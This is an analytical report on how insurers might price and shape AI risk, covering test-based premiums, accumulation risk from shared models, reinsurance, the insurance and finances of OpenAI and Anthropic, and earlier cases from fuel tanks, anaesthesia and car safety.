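The bank would save $200,000 a year in premiums by choosing the safer agent.

The formula could count some precautions twice. If the bank's safeguards were on during the tests, they have already lowered the measured failure rate. An insurer that then gives another discount for those safeguards may charge too little.

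### Whether test scores predict losses

In the example, the insurer knows the failure rate. Suppose instead that it knows only that the bank's agent passed all 5,000 simulated calls in a test. Even if those calls were a fair sample of real ones, the insurer could be 95 percent confident only that the agent fails fewer than about 6 times in 10,000 calls. At that rate, the agent would fail 1,200 times a year and the premium in the example would be $1.2 million. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the right premium would be $200,000, but the insurer couldn't tell from the test which rate was closer to the truth.

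More tests would narrow the range. After 300,000 calls with no failures, the insurer could be equally confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Automated testers could make that many calls, so cost may not be the main obstacle.

Making the simulated calls resemble real ones is harder. Many of AIUC's tests are deliberate attacks, and a system that resists attacks may still misunderstand ordinary customers. A system could also fail half of a set of very difficult attacks yet rarely cause a loss in actual use. Insurers need to know how test results relate to claims before they can use those results to set prices.

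Companies may also prepare for the tests. Since AIUC helps them meet the standard first, a good score could mean that a company fixed a real problem or only that its system got better at the kind of questions AIUC asks. AIUC can reduce this problem by changing its tests every quarter, but that makes scores harder to compare between quarters.

Trout and colleagues accept some of these limits. They think standard benchmarks, which test many systems on the same questions, are better for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular use. They also expect insurers to learn from the first years of frequent audits which tests best predict losses. So their plan still needs past claims, though it is meant to avoid relying on them.

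That isn't necessarily a contradiction. Last year's claims may be little help in predicting how much next year's agents will cost insurers, but insurers could use them to check whether the systems that scored badly last year had more claims than those that scored well. For now, a price based on test scores is an educated guess. If that pattern held for several generations of models, insurers would have good reason to trust the same kind of test on a new one.

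Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers priced the risk of accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants. This supports the idea that technical inspection can make up for a lack of past claims. But a nuclear plant stays much the same for decades, while an AI agent may run on a different model by the end of the year.

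### Whether safer customers pay less

Armilla says its AI insurance policies reward safer systems. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published on the company's website, Dawson and Wahl (2026) write that Armilla uses test results and evidence of good management to set the terms and price of its policies. They give no example of customers who paid different premiums because of their test results.

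Some of the evidence Armilla accepts may reveal little about how safe a system is. Dawson and Wahl mention ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Trout and colleagues, it requires a company to test its systems but sets no minimum score and does not mention made-up answers. A discount for meeting the standard would reward a company for having a process, whether or not its chatbot was accurate. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires minimum scores. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC, and say the other co-authors checked the comparison for fairness.

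A minimum score alone gives companies only a limited incentive to make their systems safer. Suppose a system qualifies if it fails no more than 5 percent of the tests. A company whose system fails 8 percent has to improve it, but one whose system fails 4 percent gains nothing from reducing that to 1 percent unless its insurer adjusts the premium.

Trout and colleagues say insurers should make such adjustments. To show that this is possible, they cite discounts of up to about 40 percent in nuclear insurance and up to 25 percent for careful customers in cyber insurance. The cyber figure is hard to reconcile with the small discounts that underwriters described to Woods and Moore, though that research is older.

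An insurer can also reward safety by refusing customers whose systems are unsafe. In 2025 an executive at Chaucer, which backs Armilla's policies, told the Financial Times that Chaucer would not cover AI systems it considered too likely to break down. This is a statement of intent, and it would be more convincing if Chaucer said how many applicants it had turned away and how many then fixed their systems.

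Loss figures would be the best evidence. American regulators collect them for cyber insurance, which let Trout and colleagues compare cyber insurers' results. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report the same figures for AI policies, including the number in force, the premiums customers pay and the share of premiums paid out in claims. As with cyber insurance, low losses alone would not prove that insurers had made anyone safer. Researchers would also need to know whether customers had fewer accidents after an insurer tested them than before.

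Outside insurers pay the claims under the ElevenLabs policy, while AIUC writes the standard, helps customers meet it, runs the tests and issues the certificate. If AIUC earns the same whether or not its customers have accidents, it has much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors Weil criticises. A contract that made it share the insurers' losses would give it a reason to be strict.

Fortune reports that AIUC's early investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside checks on AI. It also warned that relying on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a common flaw, every insurer that relied on them would underprice the same risk.

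### Whether the pressure reaches the companies that build models

AIUC-1 sets requirements for the company that sells or uses an agent, but not for the company that supplies the agent's underlying model. ElevenLabs builds its own speech models, so AIUC's tests can give it a reason to improve them. But its customers can use another developer's language model to decide what the agent says, and AIUC-1 sets no requirements for that developer.

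Customers could still put some pressure on a developer, since companies whose agents kept failing AIUC's tests might switch to another model. But, like the NHS's purchasing conditions, this pressure would mostly reward accuracy in ordinary use and do little to prevent rare disasters.

To limit accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including made-up answers, defects and outages. Some insurers already exclude large outages at model providers.

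A broad version of this exclusion would remove much of the coverage customers want. Made-up answers are one of the main causes of loss that separate AI policies cover, and they often come from the underlying model. The insurer would pay if the bank's agent promised false refunds because the bank had given it an outdated list of fees, but could refuse if the model had invented the refunds.

The exclusion would also weaken the insurer's interest in safer models. Suppose one model would invent refunds in 100 of the bank's calls each year and another in 300, and each such call would cost the bank $500. The safer model would save the bank $100,000 a year in uninsured losses, so the bank would have a reason to choose it if it could tell which model was safer. The insurer would not pay for either model's mistakes, so it would have no reason to compare them or offer a discount for the safer one.

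An insurer could instead cover these failures and cap its total payments for any single defect. Without a cap, one defect could cost an insurer as much as $2.5 billion if it had 500 customers with a $5 million limit each. A $100 million cap would make that risk manageable, and the insurer would still lose money when a model failed. But if every customer claimed the full limit, each would receive only four cents per dollar of cover.

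In the longer run, Trout and colleagues want model developers to share data with insurers, such as how much a customer uses a model and whether the safety filters are on. This would make testing cheaper and let insurers cover many smaller businesses. But an insurer that needed data from the three main developers to price its policies would find it hard to demand that those developers build their models differently.

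## Whether insurers can cover the largest developers, and whether those developers need them

An insurer can make demands of an AI developer only if it can sell enough cover and the developer wants to buy it. The largest developers could cause losses too big for any insurer to pay. In 2026 at least one of them, Anthropic, became rich enough to pay for most smaller losses itself.

### Why a shared fault costs so much to insure

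Insurers rely on most accidents being unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals for $10 million each, and each has a 1 in 100 chance every year of claiming the full amount. On average, ten hospitals claim each year and the insurer pays $100 million. If the hospitals' mistakes are unrelated, the number of claims is usually close to ten. European rules require insurers to be able to survive the worst year out of 200, and in that year only about 19 hospitals would claim.

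Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals run the same AI model, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a single fault makes them all claim. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It needs investors to put up the difference in advance, and in this example they want 8 percent a year for taking the risk.

| | Unrelated mistakes | One fault in a shared model |
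|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in the worst year out of 200 | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $7 million | $792 million |
| Premium per hospital, before expenses | $107,000 | $892,000 |

The second premium is almost 9 percent of the coverage limit. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 percent of the limit for AI catastrophes, mainly because they have so little evidence about the risk. In this example, accumulation risk alone brings the premium close to that level, even though the insurer knows the odds exactly.

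Insuring more hospitals makes an insurer's yearly costs more predictable only if the hospitals' mistakes are unrelated. In that case, the worst year out of 200 would cost almost twice as much as an average year with 1,000 hospitals, but less than one and a half times as much with 4,000. If the hospitals all use the same model, going from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the possible bill from $10 billion to $40 billion.

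Real insurers fall between the two columns. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers supply 80 percent of AI systems. If that is right and the three have equal shares, about 270 of the 1,000 hospitals depend on each. A fault that caused a loss at all 270 would cost $2.7 billion. But many hospitals might have a nurse who checks the model's rankings, and if only one in 20 of the 270 suffered a loss, the total would be about $130 million, as in an ordinary bad year. Insurers have little evidence about which outcome is more likely, because they have not yet had to pay for a large failure of a shared model.

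Insurers would still be exposed to AI risk if they refused to cover companies that use AI. Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A criminal with a model like that could attack thousands of companies that had never bought an AI product, and those companies would file claims with their cyber insurers.

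### What insurers paid after the CrowdStrike outage

The closest thing to a test so far involved ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

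Insurers paid relatively little for the CrowdStrike outage because their policies already limited what they would cover. Many cyber policies cover lost business only after a system has been down for eight hours or more, and large companies often have deductibles in the millions. The affected companies bore most of the cost. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability at single-digit millions.

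CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one would reach only some customers before engineers noticed. Angry customers and a fall of about a third in its share price probably did more than insurers to bring about this change.

An AI failure could be harder to contain than the CrowdStrike outage. The computer crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes. A triage model that ranked some patients too low might go on doing so for months without hospitals noticing, which would add to the claims the insurer had to pay.

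### How much cover one company could buy

Trout estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. That is nearly 2% of the roughly $1.1 trillion of capital held by American property and casualty insurers, which cover almost everything except life and health. That capital also has to pay for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure, so they cannot stake much of it on one customer.

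No insurer sells anything like this for AI. Trout and colleagues put the largest separate AI policies at $50 million, one four-hundredth of $20 billion. They think total cover for a large business could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and build common tools for estimating losses. A company usually buys that much cover as a *tower*, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each policy starts to pay when the one below it runs out.

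Insurers' record with natural disasters gives some support to this optimism. In many recent years they have paid out more than $100 billion for disasters and stayed in business. They were less resilient in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and several insurers failed. The rest then began to rely on computer models of where storms would hit and what they would destroy. But insurers can balance one region against another because a hurricane in Florida does no damage in Japan, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model could affect both on the same day.

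Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who co-wrote the report with Trout, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company that used an AI agent. He said they could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has little reason to exaggerate what insurers can't cover.

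### What reinsurers have said and done

Accumulation risk matters most to reinsurers, because each of them covers many insurers. An insurer that covers 1 percent of the country's hospitals might cover few that use a particular triage system. A reinsurer that covers 50 such insurers could be exposed to about half of all the hospitals that use it.

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, already insures the performance of AI systems, and it argued in a 2024 paper that insurers can measure the failure rates of generative models as well. Its policies cover systems that its own staff have examined, rather than whatever AI an insurer's customers happen to use. Munich Re has also said for years that private insurers cannot carry the cost of cyberwar or a collapse of critical infrastructure.

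A 2024 Swiss Re study ranked industries by their risk from AI. It put information technology first for the present and health care and pharmaceuticals first for the coming decade. The ranking helps an insurer decide which customers to question, but the largest possible loss depends on how many customers use the same model.

Lloyd's of London has estimated the cost of related disasters. In 2018 Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR calculated that if one of the three leading cloud providers went down for three to six days, American companies would lose about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. In its 2024 report on generative AI, Lloyd's expected criminals to use the technology mainly to launch more attacks,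 and more varied ones.

The cloud study is the most useful of these for AI, since an outage at an AI provider would affect a company much as an outage at its cloud provider would. But a faulty model, unlike one that is down, keeps working and gives wrong answers. Trout and colleagues still list AI catastrophe scenarios among the things reinsurers and modelling companies need to build, and want Lloyd's and financial regulators to commission some.

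### How a reinsurer's refusal reaches the customer

Most reinsurance contracts last a year, and many start on 1 January, so in early December 2026 insurers and reinsurers were still settling terms for 2027. The contracts are private, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many exclude AI for 2026 or 2027. Reinsurance prices fell at the January 2026 renewals because reinsurers had plenty of capital. That made it harder for any one reinsurer to insist on an unpopular exclusion, since an insurer could go to a competitor.

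An AI exclusion by reinsurers would quickly change what coverage hospitals could buy. In the invented hospital case, the insurer paid $20 million and recovered $15 million from its reinsurer. If it covers 100 hospital groups on the same terms, it could lose up to $500 million from one shared fault with reinsurance, and up to $2 billion without it. An insurer that cannot risk $2 billion would have to cut each policy's limit from $20 million to $5 million or exclude AI too.

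This happened with terrorism. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of them excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal the following January. Insurers, left to carry the risk alone, asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too, and nearly every state agreed within a few months. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Withdrawing cover could stop other people's business, but a property developer who couldn't buy terrorism cover had no way to make an attack less likely.

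Reinsurers can also make narrower demands. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers press insurers to make certain safety standards a minimum for cover, and to require a technical report on the cause before settling a major claim. They also want reinsurers to help pay for a research body, modelled on the American institute that crash-tests cars, to study how AI agents fail when many companies use them. These are still proposals, but one reinsurer's demands could reach dozens of insurers and thousands of deployers, and a research body could examine the developers' models directly.

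Lloyd's, whose rules bind every insurer in its market, has already used this sort of power for cyber insurance. From March 2023, it required separate cyber policies to exclude certain government-backed attacks. Lloyd's did this to protect the market from a loss it could not pay, and the rule placed no requirements on the companies that might be attacked.

Even without an exclusion, a reinsurer's share can depend on what counts as one event. Suppose a reinsurer pays an insurer's losses above $50 million from any single event, and a faulty model causes errors at 100 hospitals, each leading to a $2 million claim. If the fault counts as one event, the losses total $200 million and the reinsurer pays $150 million. If each hospital's error counts as a separate event, every loss falls below $50 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to state in their policies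 what links several claims. An insurer that leaves this vague may not know how much reinsurance it has until after a failure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Aon had helped OpenAI buy cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Another person who knew about the policy said the amount was much lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need if it lost one of the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against it.

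Leaked accounts put OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If an insurer threatened to cancel a $300 million policy unless OpenAI delayed a model, OpenAI would risk losing coverage equal to about five days of operating losses at that rate.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has also discussed setting money aside and creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. OpenAI would still pay for its own accidents, but the captive might bring in some outside scrutiny, because captives can buy cover directly from reinsurers. A reinsurer that agreed to pay losses above the captive's first $1 billion, for example, would have a reason to send engineers to inspect OpenAI. But few reinsurers want to sell such cover.

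OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so no public document establishes how much insurance it has. Anthropic's prospectus is public, and in it the company warns investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do (quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic adds that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

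Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about what insurance is available, since Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. The warning also mentions expertise, and if insurers don't know enough to cover a frontier developer, they also don't know enough to tell it which precautions to take.

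Anthropic's standard contracts would leave losses with customers, but Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company does not know whether contractual limits on its liability will hold up when AI agents cause harm.

Anthropic has also accepted unlimited liability for certain third-party claims in some agreements with the outside organisations that evaluate its models, Franzen reports. If a model being tested for its ability to break into computers got into a stranger's network, the stranger might sue the evaluator, which could be a small non-profit unable to pay. An evaluator therefore has good reason to refuse the work unless the developer takes on that risk. Business customers, by contrast, could recover only a year's fees under Anthropic's standard terms in 2025. Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will inspect developers, but in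 these agreements the developer is insuring its own inspectors.

### How Anthropic paid for its copyright settlement

Anthropic's largest known settlement was with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In September 2025 it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

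Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that insurance did not pay for all of its settlement with the authors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers may have paid a large part or very little. Either way, the company could afford the settlement. Three days before the authors' lawyers filed it in court, Anthropic had announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors.

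Anthropic is also paying in instalments. Under the agreement, it owed $300 million after the judge's preliminary approval, another $300 million after final approval, and then two payments of $450 million. Anthropic made the first $450 million payment on 19 August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The second is due by 25 September 2027, or sooner if the company raises enough money, so November's share sale may have brought it forward.

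Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, or $72 billion for 480,000 books. A jury would probably have awarded much less, but even a quarter of the maximum would have been more than Anthropic had just raised. The threat came from a court, and no insurer appears to have had a part in the decision to destroy the files.

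### Developers are much richer than they were in 2025

A $20 billion court award could no longer bankrupt Anthropic, though Trout judged from mid-2025 figures that an award of that size could bankrupt many AI start-ups. Mowshowitz writes that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

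Apart from Berkshire Hathaway, which owns one of the world's largest reinsurance businesses, every insurer that Anthropic might ask for cover had less cash than Anthropic did. This makes it hard to see what most of them could offer, although Anthropic didn't necessarily have more money overall, because insurers keep most of their assets in bonds and shares.

The share sale in November added about $117 billion to the $131 billion, giving Anthropic roughly $250 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since. A $20 billion award would be about 8 percent of that. Franzen reports that Anthropic's business also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026.

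This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to prevent a $20 billion accident than it had in 2025, because a developer that can pay for the harm it causes has more to lose from a lawsuit. It also gives Anthropic less reason to buy insurance. If such an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, it would cost Anthropic an average of $200 million a year. A policy to cover it, priced at a tenth of the limit, would cost $2 billion a year. A company that the accident would bankrupt might consider paying ten times the average loss, if it could find the money, but Anthropic would do better not to buy the policy.

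The oil company BP reasoned this way in the early 1990s when it stopped buying insurance for most losses above $10 million, as the finance scholars Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith described in 1993. BP could afford most of these losses, and insurers could offer little cover for the biggest ones. It kept insuring small losses, partly because insurers were good at handling the claims. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 while drilling a well for BP, killing 11 people, BP's captive insurer covered $700 million. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion, and the company sold businesses and suspended its dividend to pay.

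Anthropic's cash is less secure than BP's oil fields were. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, including one lease that will cost $125.2 billion over five years. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements. A large court award that came when money was short could therefore cost the company more than the award itself. Williams thinks Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if its revenue stops growing quickly. It might then want insurance, but insurers would be less willing to provide it.

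OpenAI is in a weaker position. A $20 billion award would be about as large as its operating loss for 2025, and would use up all the money it was recently trying to raise. Investors may be less willing to pay for past accidents than for new data centres. Of the leading developers, OpenAI is probably the most likely to accept an insurer's conditions in return for a very large policy.

Trout also had doubts about xAI, but its owner, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in June 2026, so xAI may now have more money behind it. His view that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion award still holds. Smaller companies can be judgment-proof, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed.

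### Cover that rich companies still want

Even very rich companies buy some insurance. Business customers and landlords often require it, and lenders usually want cover on the buildings and equipment they finance. These customers and lenders mostly ask for proof that a policy exists, and rarely ask whether the insurer has looked at the developer's safety tests.

Directors' insurance gives an insurer more influence. Directors can be sued personally, and a policy protects their own savings if the company cannot pay for them or is not legally allowed to. A director who could not get this cover might refuse to serve. After the Boeing settlement, in which insurers paid $237.5 million on the directors' behalf, a careful insurer might well ask how an AI developer's board oversees safety. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed that its directors' cover was becoming more expensive.

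But a company can sometimes find a substitute for directors' cover as well. Tesla decided in 2019 that insurers were asking too much for it, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed to provide the protection himself for a year instead. Directors may not have liked depending on the man they were supposed to supervise. Anthropic's seven co-founders, with about $20 billion of shares each at the offer price, could afford to provide similar protection.

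### A loss of $1 billion, $20 billion or $500 billion

Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay for harm to outsiders, and Anthropic has $300 million in liability insurance, the amount OpenAI reportedly bought. Anthropic also has $250 billion in cash.

| Court award | Anthropic's insurers pay | Anthropic pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | $0.3 billion | $19.7 billion | $0 |
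| $500 billion | $0.3 billion | At most about $250 billion | At least about $250 billion |

At $1 billion, the insurers pay a substantial part and have good reason to look closely at what Anthropic does. But they have little power to change it, because Anthropic could do without them. The same policy would give them a good deal of power over a start-up with $100 million in the bank.

The $20 billion loss equals the most that Trout thinks one company could insure. An insurer or group of insurers that offered that much coverage would have a strong reason to inspect the developer, and could send engineers to do it for a tiny fraction of the premium. OpenAI might agree to their terms, but Anthropic and Google could refuse and pay for the accident themselves, unless a law or a lender made them buy the policy.

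If Anthropic owed victims $500 billion, it would need hundreds of billions of dollars of insurance, but insurers' capacity runs out at about $20 billion. Victims would also have to share what Anthropic had with its other creditors. If suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken computing contracts and ranked equally with the victims, everyone would get about 31 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive about $155 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, might be able to pay more by borrowing and selling new shares, if investors still trusted it. Governments would have to decide how much of the remainder to cover. Trout and colleagues think losses on this scale need other arrangements, such as a mutual, catastrophe bonds or a government backstop.

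Even if Anthropic had never bought a policy, insurers would have to pay their other customers for closed factories, damaged buildings and lost business in such a disaster. If those policies covered 10 to 20 percent of the harm, as Parametrix expected for the CrowdStrike outage, insurers would owe $50 billion to $100 billion, about what they might pay for natural disasters in a year. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

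Those insurers would have no contract with Anthropic, so they couldn't set conditions before the disaster. They could sue afterwards, but they would have to wait with the other creditors to be paid. They could best protect themselves by pressing for stricter rules on developers in advance, as American car insurers did when they lobbied for airbags. But car insurers could estimate the value of airbags from years of crash claims, and insurers have no such record for an AI catastrophe.

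## Whether insurance has reduced harm in other industries

Both sides of the argument about AI insurance cite older industries. Much of their evidence describes what insurers did, with little about how accidents changed as a result. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, for example, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers, though an insurer could use all seven without preventing any injuries. They look for these methods in five fields, including cars, guns and medicine.

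Abraham and Schwarcz's test is harder to pass. It asks whether people with insurance cause less harm than they would with none.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurance has reduced harm comes from petrol stations. Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were bare steel, which rusts, and a leak can spread into drinking water. In 1988 the federal government required owners to obtain at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana helped them by creating state funds that paid for clean-ups, mainly out of a fuel tax. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or 30 years old.

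By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for dangerous tanks. In 2004 one charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

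| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Over eight years, that comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost $400 million to clean up.

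Owners acted because replacing old tanks lowered their premiums. An owner with three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old could save about $3,300 a year by replacing them. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, which got rid of old tanks faster than sites in Illinois did. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. These had leaked more than the sites that closed in Illinois, though the share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan.

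Regulation and new technology are unlikely to explain the difference, because owners in all three states faced the same federal deadlines and could buy the same rustproof tanks. But Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without private insurance, then private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Only Michigan changed its system, so something else particular to that state could also have contributed. Yin and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

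Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised premiums by 10 to 20 percent at one large insurer. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners did so. An owner who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and a prospective buyer of the site would test the soil.

The more serious limitation is that the study compares two kinds of insurance, rather than insurance with no insurance. A state fund that charges everyone the same is also insurance, and it creates a great deal of moral hazard. Trout cites the study as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but the study's design does not support that claim. Most of the leaks were not catastrophes either, since the average one cost $125,000 to clean up.

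Insurance may well have worked better here than no insurance, because many small owners lacked the money to pay damages. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines do little to deter such firms, which also ignore safety rules. But the Michigan figures show only that people who must have insurance take more care when its price depends on their risk.

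### How anaesthesia became safer

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid to injured patients, and their premiums were rising sharply. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, the president of their professional society, responded with several safety programmes. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) recounts the history of one of them, in which volunteer anaesthetists visited insurers' offices and read the files on closed claims. By 1999 they had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

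The files revealed dangers that were too rare for one hospital to notice. Among the first 900 claims were 14 from healthy young patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the others suffered brain damage, although their doctors had followed the accepted treatment. The project recommended giving adrenaline sooner. It also found that breathing problems caused a large share of deaths and brain damage. The society considered this evidence when it began to require pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure blood oxygen.

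Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Deaths did fall, but estimates of how far vary enormously. AORN (2005), an association of operating-room nurses, gives a fall from one death in 5,000 patients in the 1980s to one in 200,000 or fewer, at least a fortyfold improvement. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* puts the modern American rate at one in 15,000. According to *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, most recent studies find a rate two or three times lower than studies from the 1980s did.

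Deaths and brain damage fell from 56 percent of the project's claims in the 1970s to 31 percent in the early 1990s. This does not show that these injuries became less common. Cheney points out that their share could have fallen because more people claimed for minor injuries. The project also had no count of the operations the insured doctors had performed, so it could not calculate a rate of injury.

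Several other things changed around the same time. Researchers had begun to study anaesthetic accidents in the 1970s, manufacturers were selling better monitors, and in 1982 a television documentary warned Americans that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists these causes alongside the price of insurance.

Even the number of lives the oximeter saved is uncertain. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which the device reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no clear effect on deaths. Deaths are so rare that the trials were too small to detect an effect on them. Accidents also became rarer at Harvard's hospitals after the hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, but there had been only 11 serious accidents in more than a million operations,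 so the change could have been due to chance.

Insurers did contribute. Their premiums alarmed the doctors, their files contained the evidence, and some insurers then gave discounts for adopting the remedy. One in Louisiana required pulse oximeters and cut premiums by 20 percent, and one in Kansas cut them by 25 percent for following the society's monitoring standards, according to APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*. These discounts were far larger than the ones that cyber underwriters described to Woods and Moore. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* reported that anaesthetists' premiums at three insurers also fell, from five times the lowest rate for any doctor to 3.5 or three times that rate.

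But the anaesthetists' society started the project and paid for all of it. Doctors owned the Kansas insurer, and the Harvard medical community owned the insurer that led the effort at Harvard. Trout observes that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as regulators involve mutual insurers. In anaesthesia, at least, much of the pressure came from a profession that wanted to lower its own costs.

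### Electrical goods and cars

Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The laboratory tested products, and manufacturers could put its mark on those that passed. City inspectors and large buyers came to look for the mark, which gave manufacturers a reason to meet the laboratory's standards even if they never dealt with a fire insurer.

Electrical products became much safer over the following century, but nobody appears to have measured how much of this the laboratory caused. Wiring also improved, injured customers sued, and cities adopted electrical codes. Those codes often relied on the laboratory's standards, so it would be hard to separate their effects from the laboratory's even with better records.

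The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has had a clearer effect on manufacturers. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Many of the first cars tested did badly, and manufacturers changed their designs. The number of lives this saved is harder to estimate, because road deaths also depend on seat belts, drunk driving, speed limits and federal safety standards. Insurers lobbied for some of the regulation, including the rule on airbags, so its effects are not entirely separate from theirs.

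The institute is a useful precedent for AI because it influences companies that its members mostly do not insure. A hospital's insurer has no contract with the developer of the hospital's triage system, just as a driver's insurer usually has none with the car's manufacturer. A research body like the one Trout and colleagues propose could still test AI models and publish the results. Hospitals might then choose safer models, as some drivers choose safer cars. The results would be much less informative about a disaster that no test had simulated.

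### When insurance raised the number of deaths

The clearest evidence against insurance reducing harm also comes from car insurance. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who compared traffic deaths across American states as many of them made insurance compulsory. Deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. The study comes closer to Abraham and Schwarcz's test than the fuel tank study does, because it compares more insurance with less. Its conclusion still depends on the states not having changed something else that affected road deaths at the same time.

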